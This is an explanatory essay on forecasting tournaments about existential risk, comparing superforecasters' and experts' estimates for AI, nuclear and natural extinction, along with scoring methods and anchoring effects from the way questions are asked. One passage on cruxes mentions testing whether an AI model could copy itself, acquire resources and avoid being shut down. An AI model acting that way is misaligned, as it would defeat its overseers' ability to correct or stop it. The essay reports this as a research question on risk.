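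In the 2025 version, the researchers concede that it may have been a mistake not to keep participants anonymous after the first stage. People find it easier to change their minds in private than after defending a position in front of teammates. Anonymity throughout would have brought the tournament closer to the Delphi technique that Beard, Rowe and Fox recommended for the field.

### Pessimism about human-made dangers

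Karger offered Rodriguez and Harris several possible reasons why XPT participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pathogens. Some people may think the world is fragile, while others think it recovers well from shocks. Some may just be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Or people may expect advances in AI to make pandemics and nuclear war more likely, in which case one belief raises all three estimates.

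The first two reasons would affect only the general level of a person's estimates, not their ranking. The third is a bigger problem because the ranking then depends on which heading people put the overlapping scenarios under.

The experts put the chance of extinction from natural disasters such as asteroid impacts at about 0.004%. That is almost exactly the superforecasters' figure, so the experts were not more pessimistic about everything.

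| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Specialists' median ÷ superforecasters' median |
|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 100 |
| AI | 8 |
| Nuclear weapons | 7 |
| Natural causes other than disease | 1 |

Before the tournament, Karger thought experts might be worse than superforecasters at judging small probabilities of any kind. The last row is evidence against that. He suggests that the groups agreed about natural disasters because both could start from the geological and astronomical record, whereas they had no comparable record for AI.

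The difference between the superforecasters and the specialists largely cancels out when they compare AI with nuclear weapons, but not when they compare it with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. The superforecasters thought AI about 90 times as likely as natural disasters to cause extinction, and the specialists' figures make it about 750 times as likely. Both gaps are so wide that both groups still rank AI higher.

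### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

For questions about distant dates, reciprocal scoring in the XPT worked in four steps:

1. Each participant gave their own probability, with no money at stake.
2. They also predicted the median answers of the superforecasters and of the experts, without seeing them.
3. The organisers calculated those medians.
4. The closer a participant's predictions were to the medians, the higher the score.

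The published medians mostly come from the first step, so the scoring did not directly reward people for adjusting their answers to the expected consensus. McCluskey's worry about groupthink is therefore less serious for these figures, although people who had just predicted everyone else's answers may still have moved towards them.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, explain why predicting opinions might reward accuracy. Suppose two teams of skilled forecasters must predict each other's median without communicating, and each team knows that the other is able and trying hard. A forecaster then does best by studying the question carefully and working out the true answer, because that is the best guide to what the other team will conclude. In game theory this is an equilibrium, because nobody can earn more by changing their own answer while the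 others keep theirs.

Other equilibria are also possible. If everyone expects everyone else to write 50%, writing 50% wins. The organisers therefore need rules that discourage collusion and lazy guessing. Forecasters could also converge on a well-known figure, and XPT participants could see Ord's 10% and several other estimates.

Karger described a test of the method on questions with known outcomes. The researchers divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. They paid one group for accuracy and another for predicting what superforecasters would say, and offered the third no reward for either. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. But the questions were short-range ones, on which superforecasters have a good record, so predicting their answers was close to predicting the outcomes. Whether the same is true for extinction by 2100 is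 the point in dispute. Karger and colleagues themselves advise treating such measures warily.

In the XPT, the forecasters with the best reciprocal scores were less worried about AI. Hadshar gives the medians for the top fifth of each group, which comprised 16 superforecasters and only five AI specialists.

| Risk from AI | All superforecasters | Top fifth | All AI specialists | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
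| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.002% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The top superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is barely above the 0.074% that all superforecasters gave for nuclear weapons. Their estimate for 2050 is a fifth of the group's 0.01% for nuclear weapons. If they agreed with the group about nuclear weapons, AI's lead would almost disappear for 2100 and reverse for 2050. They probably didn't, because high scorers tended to give lower estimates of catastrophic and extinction risk in general. We would need their own nuclear forecasts to know whether they ranked the two hazards differently from the group.

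There is also a good objection to trusting superforecasters more than experts. Hadshar reports that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. The two groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community, so they may have known what their friends thought.

The scoring method may also partly explain the link between high scores and low estimates. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. That mistake lowered their scores, and would have done so even if they were right about AI.

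### Eight weeks on AI alone

One response to the XPT was that participants had too many subjects to examine any of them in depth. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration on AI alone, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned participants. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and questioned outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

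At the start, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%. Eight weeks later, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Many of those who changed their estimates said the arguments were not the reason. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

The main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of participants by about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or roughly 5%.

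The sceptics' numbers help to explain why the effect is so small. According to Karger, they said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only about a 1% chance. To be consistent, they would lower their estimate only to about 0.09% without the finding. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without such a finding, but not nearly enough to agree with the sceptics.

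The 5% is a forecast, since participants had to predict how they would react to news they had not yet received, and Karger knows of no good evidence that people can do this. It also covers only one question at a time, and several surprises in the same direction might change minds far more. Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that people's views on AI risk depend partly on what their peers think.

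The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Each thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave similar chances, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

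A sceptic who ranks AI low among risks for this century might therefore rank it much higher for the next ten centuries. AI would not necessarily come first, because other risks accumulate too. The XPT superforecasters gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, which comes to about 40% over a thousand years at the same rate. The figures are not directly comparable because they describe different outcomes, but they show that a high probability over such a long period is weak evidence of how a risk ranks against others.

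The two groups also disagreed about more than AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species that drove many large mammals to extinction. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. This affects the ranking because the case for extinction from AI needs such an argument, unlike the case for extinction from an asteroid. A person who distrusts long arguments will rank AI lower even if they are no more optimistic about the world than anyone else.

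### The 38 questions with answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* summarises how accurate the forecasts were. The forecasters expected much less AI progress than occurred. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to the actual result on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians.

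| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but these were not independent tests. All four results came from the same unexpectedly rapid progress in language models, and someone who had foreseen that would have done well on every one. Multiplying the ratios between the two groups' probabilities, as if the tests were independent, would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Treating the results as a single surprise gives odds of about 2.5 to 1, which is a modest reason to prefer the experts on the speed of AI progress.

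On climate technology the forecasters made the opposite mistake, and the experts' was larger.

| Measure in 2024 | Result | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They may have done better on AI because they knew the field, or because specialists tend to expect a lot from their own technology and AI happened to progress quickly.

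Over all 38 questions, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be chance. The typical member of an educated public sample did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of participants. Yet individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was possibly enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

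The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This limits what the check can show about catastrophes, because a rule that always predicts more of the same will score well every year until a catastrophe happens, and will then miss it.

The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their risk estimates for 2100 were all close to zero. The 2025 results are therefore no basis for choosing between 0.38% and 3% as the probability of extinction from AI, or for arguing that more accurate forecasters ranked the hazards differently.

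### What errors in opposite directions do to a ranking

The forecasters' errors ran in opposite directions, so each hazard needs its own correction, and hazards with similar estimates may change places. If the forecasters had underestimated technological change by the same factor everywhere, we could correct all their figures together and the ranking would stay the same.

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in clean energy, and both errors would probably lead someone to underestimate the danger. Faster progress in AI leaves less time to make it safe, and slower progress in clean energy means more warming. The XPT has no extinction or catastrophe figure for climate change to correct, and the check found no comparable error about nuclear weapons. Of the hazards in the 2022 table, AI therefore has the clearest case for moving up.

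The superforecasters' 2.13% estimate for an AI catastrophe would not have to double to put AI ahead of nuclear weapons. They already ranked AI first for extinction, so raising that estimate would only widen its lead. However, progress on benchmarks, such as doing well on a mathematics exam, does not show that a system would harm anyone. Rapid progress could also bring earlier warnings and stricter rules.

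### If general AI arrives by 2070

Answers to the follow-up questions that assumed AGI by 2070 can be used to estimate roughly how much risk rises with faster progress. Hadshar reports these answers for both 2100 and 2200.

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

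The specialists' figure is nine times the superforecasters' in the first row, six times in the second and little more than twice in the third. As in the adversarial collaboration, much of the disagreement is about when the danger will come.

The first two rows also imply something about timing. If AI could cause extinction by 2100 only after AGI had arrived by 2070, the chance of extinction would be the chance of AGI by 2070 multiplied by the figure in the second row. For the superforecasters, 0.225% ÷ 1% gives a chance of AGI by 2070 of about 22%. Any risk from AI without AGI by that date would make the implied chance lower still. (Dividing medians is only approximate, and the follow-up question asked about extinction in general.)

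This seems to conflict with another of their answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2060, which implies at least an even chance by 2070. Perhaps they thought that a system could have all those abilities and still fall short of AGI. Otherwise, their risk forecast was too low to be consistent with their own forecast of timing.

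If the risk of an AI catastrophe rises in proportion to the chance of AGI by 2070, it would equal the 4% risk of catastrophe from nuclear weapons once the chance of AGI reached about 42%. Ord's median date of 2038 for transformative AI implies a chance well above 42%, although his definition is different. Someone who combined his dates with the superforecasters' view of how dangerous AGI would be should rank AI first for catastrophe as well as extinction.

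The superforecasters have not published a revised ranking. The institute's next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute's newer projects, such as a panel on AI progress and a survey of about 100 specialists on nuclear risk, mostly cover one danger at a time. The institute would have to ask the same people about both AI and nuclear weapons again to find out whether their ranking of catastrophe risks has changed since 2022.

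## Percentages or "1 in X": an experiment on anchoring

After four months of argument in the XPT, the AI specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was still eight times the superforecasters'. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public the question in a different form, their median estimate fell by a factor of 600,000.

### The same people, asked twice

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. They came largely from the UK and the US, according to the post by Bridget Williams and the institute. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. Their 2% for extinction from AI also fell between the other groups' figures. In an interview that Rodriguez and Harris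 published, Karger said he first wondered whether asking the superforecasters and experts had taught the institute anything.

The institute then surveyed the same sample again, using a different form. The new form listed ten events with known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

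| Median for extinction by 2100 | Percentages | "1 in X", after the examples | Fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| AI ÷ any cause | 40% | 50% | – |

The first set of answers implied that AI was 6,000 times as likely to wipe out humanity as lightning was to kill any one person, while the second implied that it was one-hundredth as likely. By comparison, a reference number fifty times larger only doubled the typical estimate in the 1978 experiments on causes of death.

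The institute showed everyone the percentage form first instead of randomly assigning people to the two forms. Some people may not have come back for the second form, but dropouts could hardly explain a change of this size.

The second answers shouldn't be treated as what people believed all along. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet, one of the best-studied hazards, at 1 in a million over a century. Extinction from any cause should be at least about that likely, yet the median on the second form was 15 times lower than Ord's figure. That median is probably too low, but this doesn't show that 5% is right.

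### AI's share of the total

The new format had roughly the effect of dividing every answer by the same number, which would lower the estimates without changing the ratios between them. The estimates fell by factors of more than half a million, while AI's share of the total rose only from 40% to 50%. On its face, this suggests that a change of format affects ratios much less than levels.

The evidence is weak, though, because on either form a coherent respondent can't rate extinction from AI as more likely than extinction from all causes combined. AI and nuclear war could be ranked in either order, but the medians that the institute highlighted include no hazard other than AI, so they don't show whether AI would have kept its rank relative to nuclear weapons. The two medians may also come from different people, so AI's share may not have been 40% or 50% in any one person's answers.

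A ratio can also stay much the same because people have stopped distinguishing between the risks. Suppose someone believes AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction and an asteroid has a 1 in a million chance. The ratio this person reports depends on how small a number they feel able to write.

| Smallest answer the person will give | AI | Asteroid | AI ÷ asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
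| 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |

This kind of limit pulls large ratios towards 1 but hardly affects ratios already close to 1, such as AI's ratio to the total. A better test would use both forms to compare AI with a hazard that people consider far less likely.

The "1 in X" format leaves more room for small probabilities, but it could also lead respondents to reverse their intended rankings. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second is more likely, because 700 is the larger number. A respondent who considers AI more dangerous than nuclear war could make the same mistake and give AI the larger X.

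### Why a number on the page changes the answer

*Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2024) describes four theories of anchoring, each of which could explain part of the fall. In the oldest, from Tversky and Kahneman, people start at the number they have seen and adjust too little, so someone who starts at 1 in 10 million would stop long before reaching 1 in 20.

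Another theory is that people who see a number think of things that fit it. After reading about lightning and future presidents, they may think of freak events rather than wars. Or the number may change how large other numbers feel. Next to the odds for lightning, 1 in 1,000 looks like a serious danger, while the same chance written as 0.1% on a percentage form looks like almost nothing.

The last theory is that respondents take the number as a hint from the researchers about what a sensible answer is. This seems likely here, because the institute offered its examples as help. Holm and colleagues cite a review of experiments on what people will pay for things, in which openly random anchors generally had smaller effects.

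Percentages may also raise answers even when no anchor is shown. Most of the percentages people meet, such as the chance of rain or of a candidate winning, lie between 1% and 99%, and anything below 1% needs decimals. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* reports that people found their own risk figures more believable as whole numbers. A respondent who means "very unlikely" may therefore write 1% or 2%. Karger's example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, whom a journalist asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. She called herself an optimist on the question and, by his paraphrase, answered "Not zero. Maybe like 15%."

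Mistakes near zero also tend to be too high. A person whose considered view is 0.1% can easily write a figure ten percentage points too high, but can't write one more than 0.1 points too low. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls this an end-of-scale effect. The effect raises a group's average more than its median, which moves only if many people make the mistake.

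Some people may also write 50% to mean that they have no idea. Karger expects that a random New Yorker asked about a very complex topic might say 50%. If a fifth of a sample did this, the group's median would rise from the middle answer of the others to the answer that 62.5% of them fall below. More people may have no idea about AI than about nuclear war, and their 50% answers would then push AI up the ranking even though none of them considers it the greater danger.

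### Separating the format from the examples

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its two surveys cover only two of the four combinations needed to separate the effects of the two changes.

| Median for extinction from AI | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 2% | ? |
| "1 in X" | ? | 1 in 30 million |

A reader of the results suggested a sharper version of the experiment. One group would answer in percentages after seeing lightning listed at 0.0003%, and another would answer "1 in X" after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on five.

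Other experiments show that the form of a question can matter on its own. *Effects of a relative-frequency elicitation question on likelihood judgment accuracy* describes three in which college students answered 40 general-knowledge questions with two options each, then judged how likely they were to be right. Some gave a probability, while others estimated how many they would get right out of 100 questions on which they felt equally certain. The "out of 100" answers tended to be lower and less scattered, and fewer expressed complete certainty. But a guess on such questions is right half the time, so these experiments can't show how large the effect is for probabilities near one in a million.

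The institute's follow-up work shows that the examples also affect people's answers. When it removed the lowest examples and asked again, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk was very low. In the second case, their number depends on the researcher's list, and it would be wrong to treat it as a probability.

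Examples can also inform people. Psychologists call a list of comparison risks a risk ladder. According to *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, earlier researchers had systematically studied ladders only as a way to tell people about risks, not to ask for their estimates. Karger tried a one-step version on Luisa Rodriguez during their interview. She guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. The comparison improved her estimate, but she could reason from lightning to stings because both kill a few people every year, and nobody can reason in the same way from lightning to AI.

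A few unusual respondents can sometimes produce an effect like this. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed experiments in which people judged an outcome less likely after learning the small probability of each path that led to it. A small group who gave extremely low answers had produced much of the effect. That can't explain the institute's result, because half the respondents on the second form must have put total extinction at about 1 in 15 million or lower.

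Holm and colleagues tested whether anchors still affect estimates when people describe a whole range of possibilities. They asked 732 people online to estimate past prices of hotel rooms in Rome. Before answering, some people judged whether the average price was above or below $134, others judged whether it was above or below $546, and a control group saw neither number. Participants then gave either a single average or a distribution showing how often they thought each price occurred. The gap between the low-anchor and high-anchor groups was 2.4 times larger for the single averages than for the distributions. Both anchors also made the distributions narrower than the control group's, which suggests that an irrelevant number made people more certain as well as less accurate.

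The result doesn't settle which theory of anchoring is right, because the researchers had predicted it on two grounds. Drawing a distribution takes effort, which could leave less for adjusting from the anchor. A distribution also looks less like the anchor than a single number does, which matters more on the other theories. Hotel prices are also very different from extinction risk. The two anchors differed by a factor of four, and most people have some idea what a hotel room costs. Extinction by 2100 either happens or doesn't, so there is no range of outcomes to draw, although a survey could ask for a distribution over the number of deaths.

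### Would specialists have changed their answers too?

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where the institute posted its results, argued that the experts' 3% estimate for AI might also reflect the percentage format. They said that someone who considers extinction from AI extremely unlikely but possible would write a few per cent when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for "1 in X". One critic asked whether people would now be quoting 1 in 50,000 as the typical expert's view if the format had been different.

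A researcher at the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that most of the experts had already thought about the subject, so the form was less likely to influence them. Superforecasters should also be more fluent with probabilities than the public. The researcher added that the team had spent little time on this effect when designing the tournament, and that its size surprised them. In March 2022, a few months before the tournament began, Karger and colleagues had listed choosing tools to elicit probabilities among ten challenges for such research.

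The XPT forecasts give the researcher some support. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million, and the experts gave about 0.004% for natural disasters by 2100. Since both groups gave very small percentages, a fall as large as the public's seems unlikely. The public is also a poor guide to the other two groups, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the public was far less accurate than they were on short-range forecasts.

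But existing views don't protect people from anchoring if they formed those views in percentages. The earlier estimates that participants saw were also percentages, and anyone who had already stated one in public had a reason to stay near it. The experts' main figures for 2100 were suspiciously round, at 3% for extinction from AI and 6% for extinction from any cause.

The "1 in X" format would matter even if it affected superforecasters and experts much less than it affected the public. One critic imagined it lowering the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000. The superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 263,000, and the AI specialists' 3% would become about 1 in 333,000. The two groups' long disagreement would almost disappear, and the specialists would be slightly less worried than the superforecasters.

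The new form would change the order of the hazards only if it affected some estimates more than others. The superforecasters rated extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons, so AI would lose first place only if the new form cut AI's estimate at least five times as much as the nuclear one. In the public survey, AI's figure fell slightly less than the total did. This is weak evidence that AI would stay first, because that depends on how its figure changes relative to the one for nuclear weapons.

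In the same interview, published in September 2024, Karger said the institute had not yet tried the second form on superforecasters or domain experts, but might. The institute was running a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on how people forecast events of low and medium probability. It had collected forecasts from a few hundred people, and some ways of asking appeared to produce more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not know whether the result would hold up.

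### Lists, sliders and lines

Many questionnaires give people a list of answers to choose from instead of letting them write their own. One survey on existential catastrophe from AI listed 33 options, from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%. A critic objected that this spacing makes low answers look normal. The critic was less concerned that the list started with the smallest numbers, which meant scrolling down three screens to reach 65%.

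The spacing also affects careless answers. Random clicks on an evenly spaced list from 0% to 100% would average 50%. On the list of 33, they would average 33%, with a median of 20%. A respondent who wanted to answer 1 in 30 million could go no lower than 1 in a million on that list.

A slider's starting position can act as an anchor. The researchers who tested the risk calculator used a slider that started in the centre, and recognised that this might pull answers towards the middle. If a slider moves only in whole percentages, small risks also become impossible to rank. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear weapons would both become 0%.

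Specialists can have trouble with a visual scale too. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), researchers asked doctors who treated cancer of the oesophagus to mark probabilities on a line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1. The doctors were uncomfortable because the line gave them so little guidance, and when they put several marks on one line, they seemed to space them to look neat. On a ten-centimetre line, 1% is a millimetre from zero, and 1 in a million is a ten-thousandth of a millimetre from it. People who spaced AI, nuclear war and asteroids neatly along such a line might get the order right, but the ratios between the probabilities would come from the spacing.

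### Asking about very small probabilities

The doctors did no better with two common alternatives. They found it very hard to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics, because the cancer is rare in the Netherlands. Choosing between lotteries took too long, and the doctors found many of the situations too rare or unethical to imagine. Both problems would be worse when estimating the risk of human extinction.

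For a ranking, it may be better to ask how many times as likely one hazard is as another than to ask for tiny probabilities. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* cites recent evidence that probabilities derived from such comparisons have an advantage over direct estimates. Its own experiment combined the comparisons with two other steps, adjusting each person's answers to fit together and giving more weight to people whose answers were more coherent. But participants in the 1978 experiments also compared causes of death in pairs, and their answers were coherent even where they had the order wrong.

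Another option is to fix the probability and ask for the quantity. A forecaster names the price that has a 10% chance of being exceeded, instead of the chance that the price will exceed $50. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared the two formats by having 1,147 people make forecasts over several surveys and repeating some questions in the other format. A survey on catastrophes could ask for the year by which the chance of extinction from AI reaches 1%, and ask the same about nuclear war. The order of the two dates would rank the two risks without anyone having to write a small probability. People who thought the chance would never reach 1% would need a way to say so.

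Goldstein and Rothschild, in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, controlled what information each person saw, so they knew the right answers. Lay people could be highly accurate, but their accuracy depended strongly on how they were asked. Karger proposes to test methods for rare events in a similar way, starting with causes of death for which there are statistics. The next question would be the chance that lightning kills a random person fifty years from now, where past records still help but technology may have changed the risk. If one form worked better on these questions, that would be a reason to prefer it for extinction from AI, but forecasters would still have no record to start from.

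## More deaths, longer periods: do the answers change enough?

Arithmetic limits how a forecast of human extinction can change when the question covers a longer period. Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next 10 years at 5% and expects the yearly risk to stay the same. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 95% for each decade and 0.95^10, or about 60%, for a century, which leaves about a 40% chance of catastrophe within 100 years.

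chance over n decades = 1 − (1 − chance over one decade)ⁿ

A person who expects the danger to grow should answer more than 40%, and a person who expects it to fade should answer less.

Some forecasters give nearly the same answer for different periods. During the Syrian civil war, Barbara Mellers and her colleagues asked one randomly chosen group how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime was to fall within three months, and another group how likely it was to fall within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six, although a constant risk would have raised 40% to 64%. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%, close to the 28% that a constant risk implies. Syria was an extreme case, and on other questions ordinary forecasters responded to the deadline, but too little. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) count sensitivity to the length of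 the period among the skills that superforecasters acquired in forecasting tournaments.

One explanation is that people weigh the arguments for and against an event and turn the result into a percentage. Those arguments are the same whatever the deadline. Someone who judged catastrophes this way would give an AI catastrophe the same probability by 2030 as by 2100, so their ranking would not reflect the risks by any particular date.

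### Public estimates for 50, 100 and 500 years

*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a test of the public's answers, run in July 2018 with 395 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant typed the percentage chance that humans would die out within each of three periods, 50, 100 and 500 years, shown in random order. Some read that humans might "go extinct" and others that they might "be wiped out", but the wording made no significant difference.

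| Period | Median answer | Constant risk, starting from the 50-year median |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1% | 1% |
| 100 years | 5% | 2% |
| 500 years | 20% | 10% |

The medians rose faster than they would if the risk were constant. They imply that the second half-century is about four times as dangerous as the first, while the four centuries after that are slightly safer per year than the first century. Some people may believe this, but rounding could also produce the pattern. Very few people gave an answer between 0% and 1%, and a third gave exactly 0% for 50 years. Someone who rounds 0.4% down to zero and then answers 5% for the next period appears to expect a sudden increase in danger.

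The average answers, 8%, 16% and 29%, seem to show the opposite problem, because a constant risk of 8% over 50 years comes to 57% over 500. But averages are a poor test of whether each person's answers are consistent. If 8% of people were certain of extinction within 50 years and everyone else ruled it out forever, every person's answers would be consistent, yet the average would stay at 8% for every period. Medians are a better test, because if everyone assumed a constant risk, the same person would give the middle answer for every period.

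The design probably made people look more sensitive to time than they are, because anyone who has just typed 5% for 100 years can see that the number for 500 years should be larger. One reader suggested comparing only the first answer each person gave, which would show how people respond to a single period, as in the Syrian experiment.

Differences between samples can also be much larger than the effect of time. The same report describes 2017 surveys in which Spencer Greenberg asked different samples of more than 200 people an identically worded question about the next 50 years. The median was 1% in one sample and 0.00001% in another, a hundred thousand times lower. Respondents chose from 18 options, six of them below 1%. If about half of a sample picks a tiny option and half picks 1% or more, a few people can move the median between the two.

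Surveys can avoid percentages by asking when extinction will happen. In 2022, 15% of Britons told YouGov that humans would die out within 500 years, 23% said never, and 27% were unsure. This is consistent with the American median of 20% for the same period, because a person who sees a one in five chance of extinction within 500 years should still pick a later date, or never, as the most likely answer. Answers about dates therefore don't show most of the risk that people see in the near future.

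### AI and nuclear weapons by 2030, 2050 and 2100

XPT participants also answered for several periods, and the superforecasters' medians changed a great deal. The table uses figures from Hadshar.

| Superforecasters' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI ÷ nuclear weapons | 0.1 | 3 | 5.1 |
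| Extinction from natural causes other than disease | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI ÷ nuclear weapons | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.53 |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030. They thought even natural causes, such as asteroids, were more likely to do so than AI. For extinction by 2050, they ranked AI first, at three times the probability they gave nuclear weapons. A statement that superforecasters rank AI above nuclear weapons is therefore incomplete unless it gives a date and specifies extinction or a smaller catastrophe.

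The forecasts don't show when the risk from AI overtakes the risk from nuclear weapons. It would happen in about 2031 if both risks grow by a fixed amount each year between 2030 and 2050, but in about 2044 if they grow by a fixed percentage.

The constant-risk benchmark helps to show whether the superforecasters thought about time or just wrote a bigger number for each later date. The forecasts cover 8, 28 and 78 years, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. With a small constant annual risk, the total risk by 2050 should therefore be 3.5 times the total by 2030, and the total by 2100 about 10 times. Asteroids and volcanoes should follow this pattern, and the medians for natural extinction do, at 3.5 and 11 times the 2030 figure. The figures for a nuclear catastrophe also fit well, at 3.7 and 8 times. The figures for extinction from AI were 300 and 3,800 times as high,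 which makes sense if the superforecasters thought the dangerous technology did not exist yet.

Two rows of forecasts fit less well. The figures for a natural catastrophe, which Hadshar gives as 0.0026%, 0.015% and 0.05%, rose about twice as fast as a constant risk would. The forecast for extinction from nuclear weapons rose 74-fold by 2100, although the forecast for a nuclear catastrophe rose only 8-fold. Taken literally, this means a nuclear catastrophe becomes about nine times as likely to end in extinction. Forecasters may have expected deadlier arsenals or had trouble with a number as small as 1 in 100,000. If we keep their 2030 figure for nuclear extinction and assume a constant risk, AI's lead in 2100 grows from 5 to 1 to about 39 to 1. AI would still rank above nuclear weapons, but the ratio depends heavily on a tiny forecast for 2030.

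AI specialists' rankings may not have reversed in the same way. Even for 2030, their median probability of extinction from AI was 20 times what the superforecasters gave for nuclear weapons.

### Saving more birds for the same money

The best-known experiments on scale insensitivity concern money and wildlife. In contingent valuation, economists ask people how much they would pay for something with no market price. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued in the 1980s that Toronto residents would pay little more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small part of the province. He thought they were expressing their values rather than putting a price on the fish.

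In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked three groups how much they would pay for a programme to save migratory birds. They told one group that the programme would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. The amounts offered barely differed between the groups, although the largest number of birds was a hundred times the smallest.

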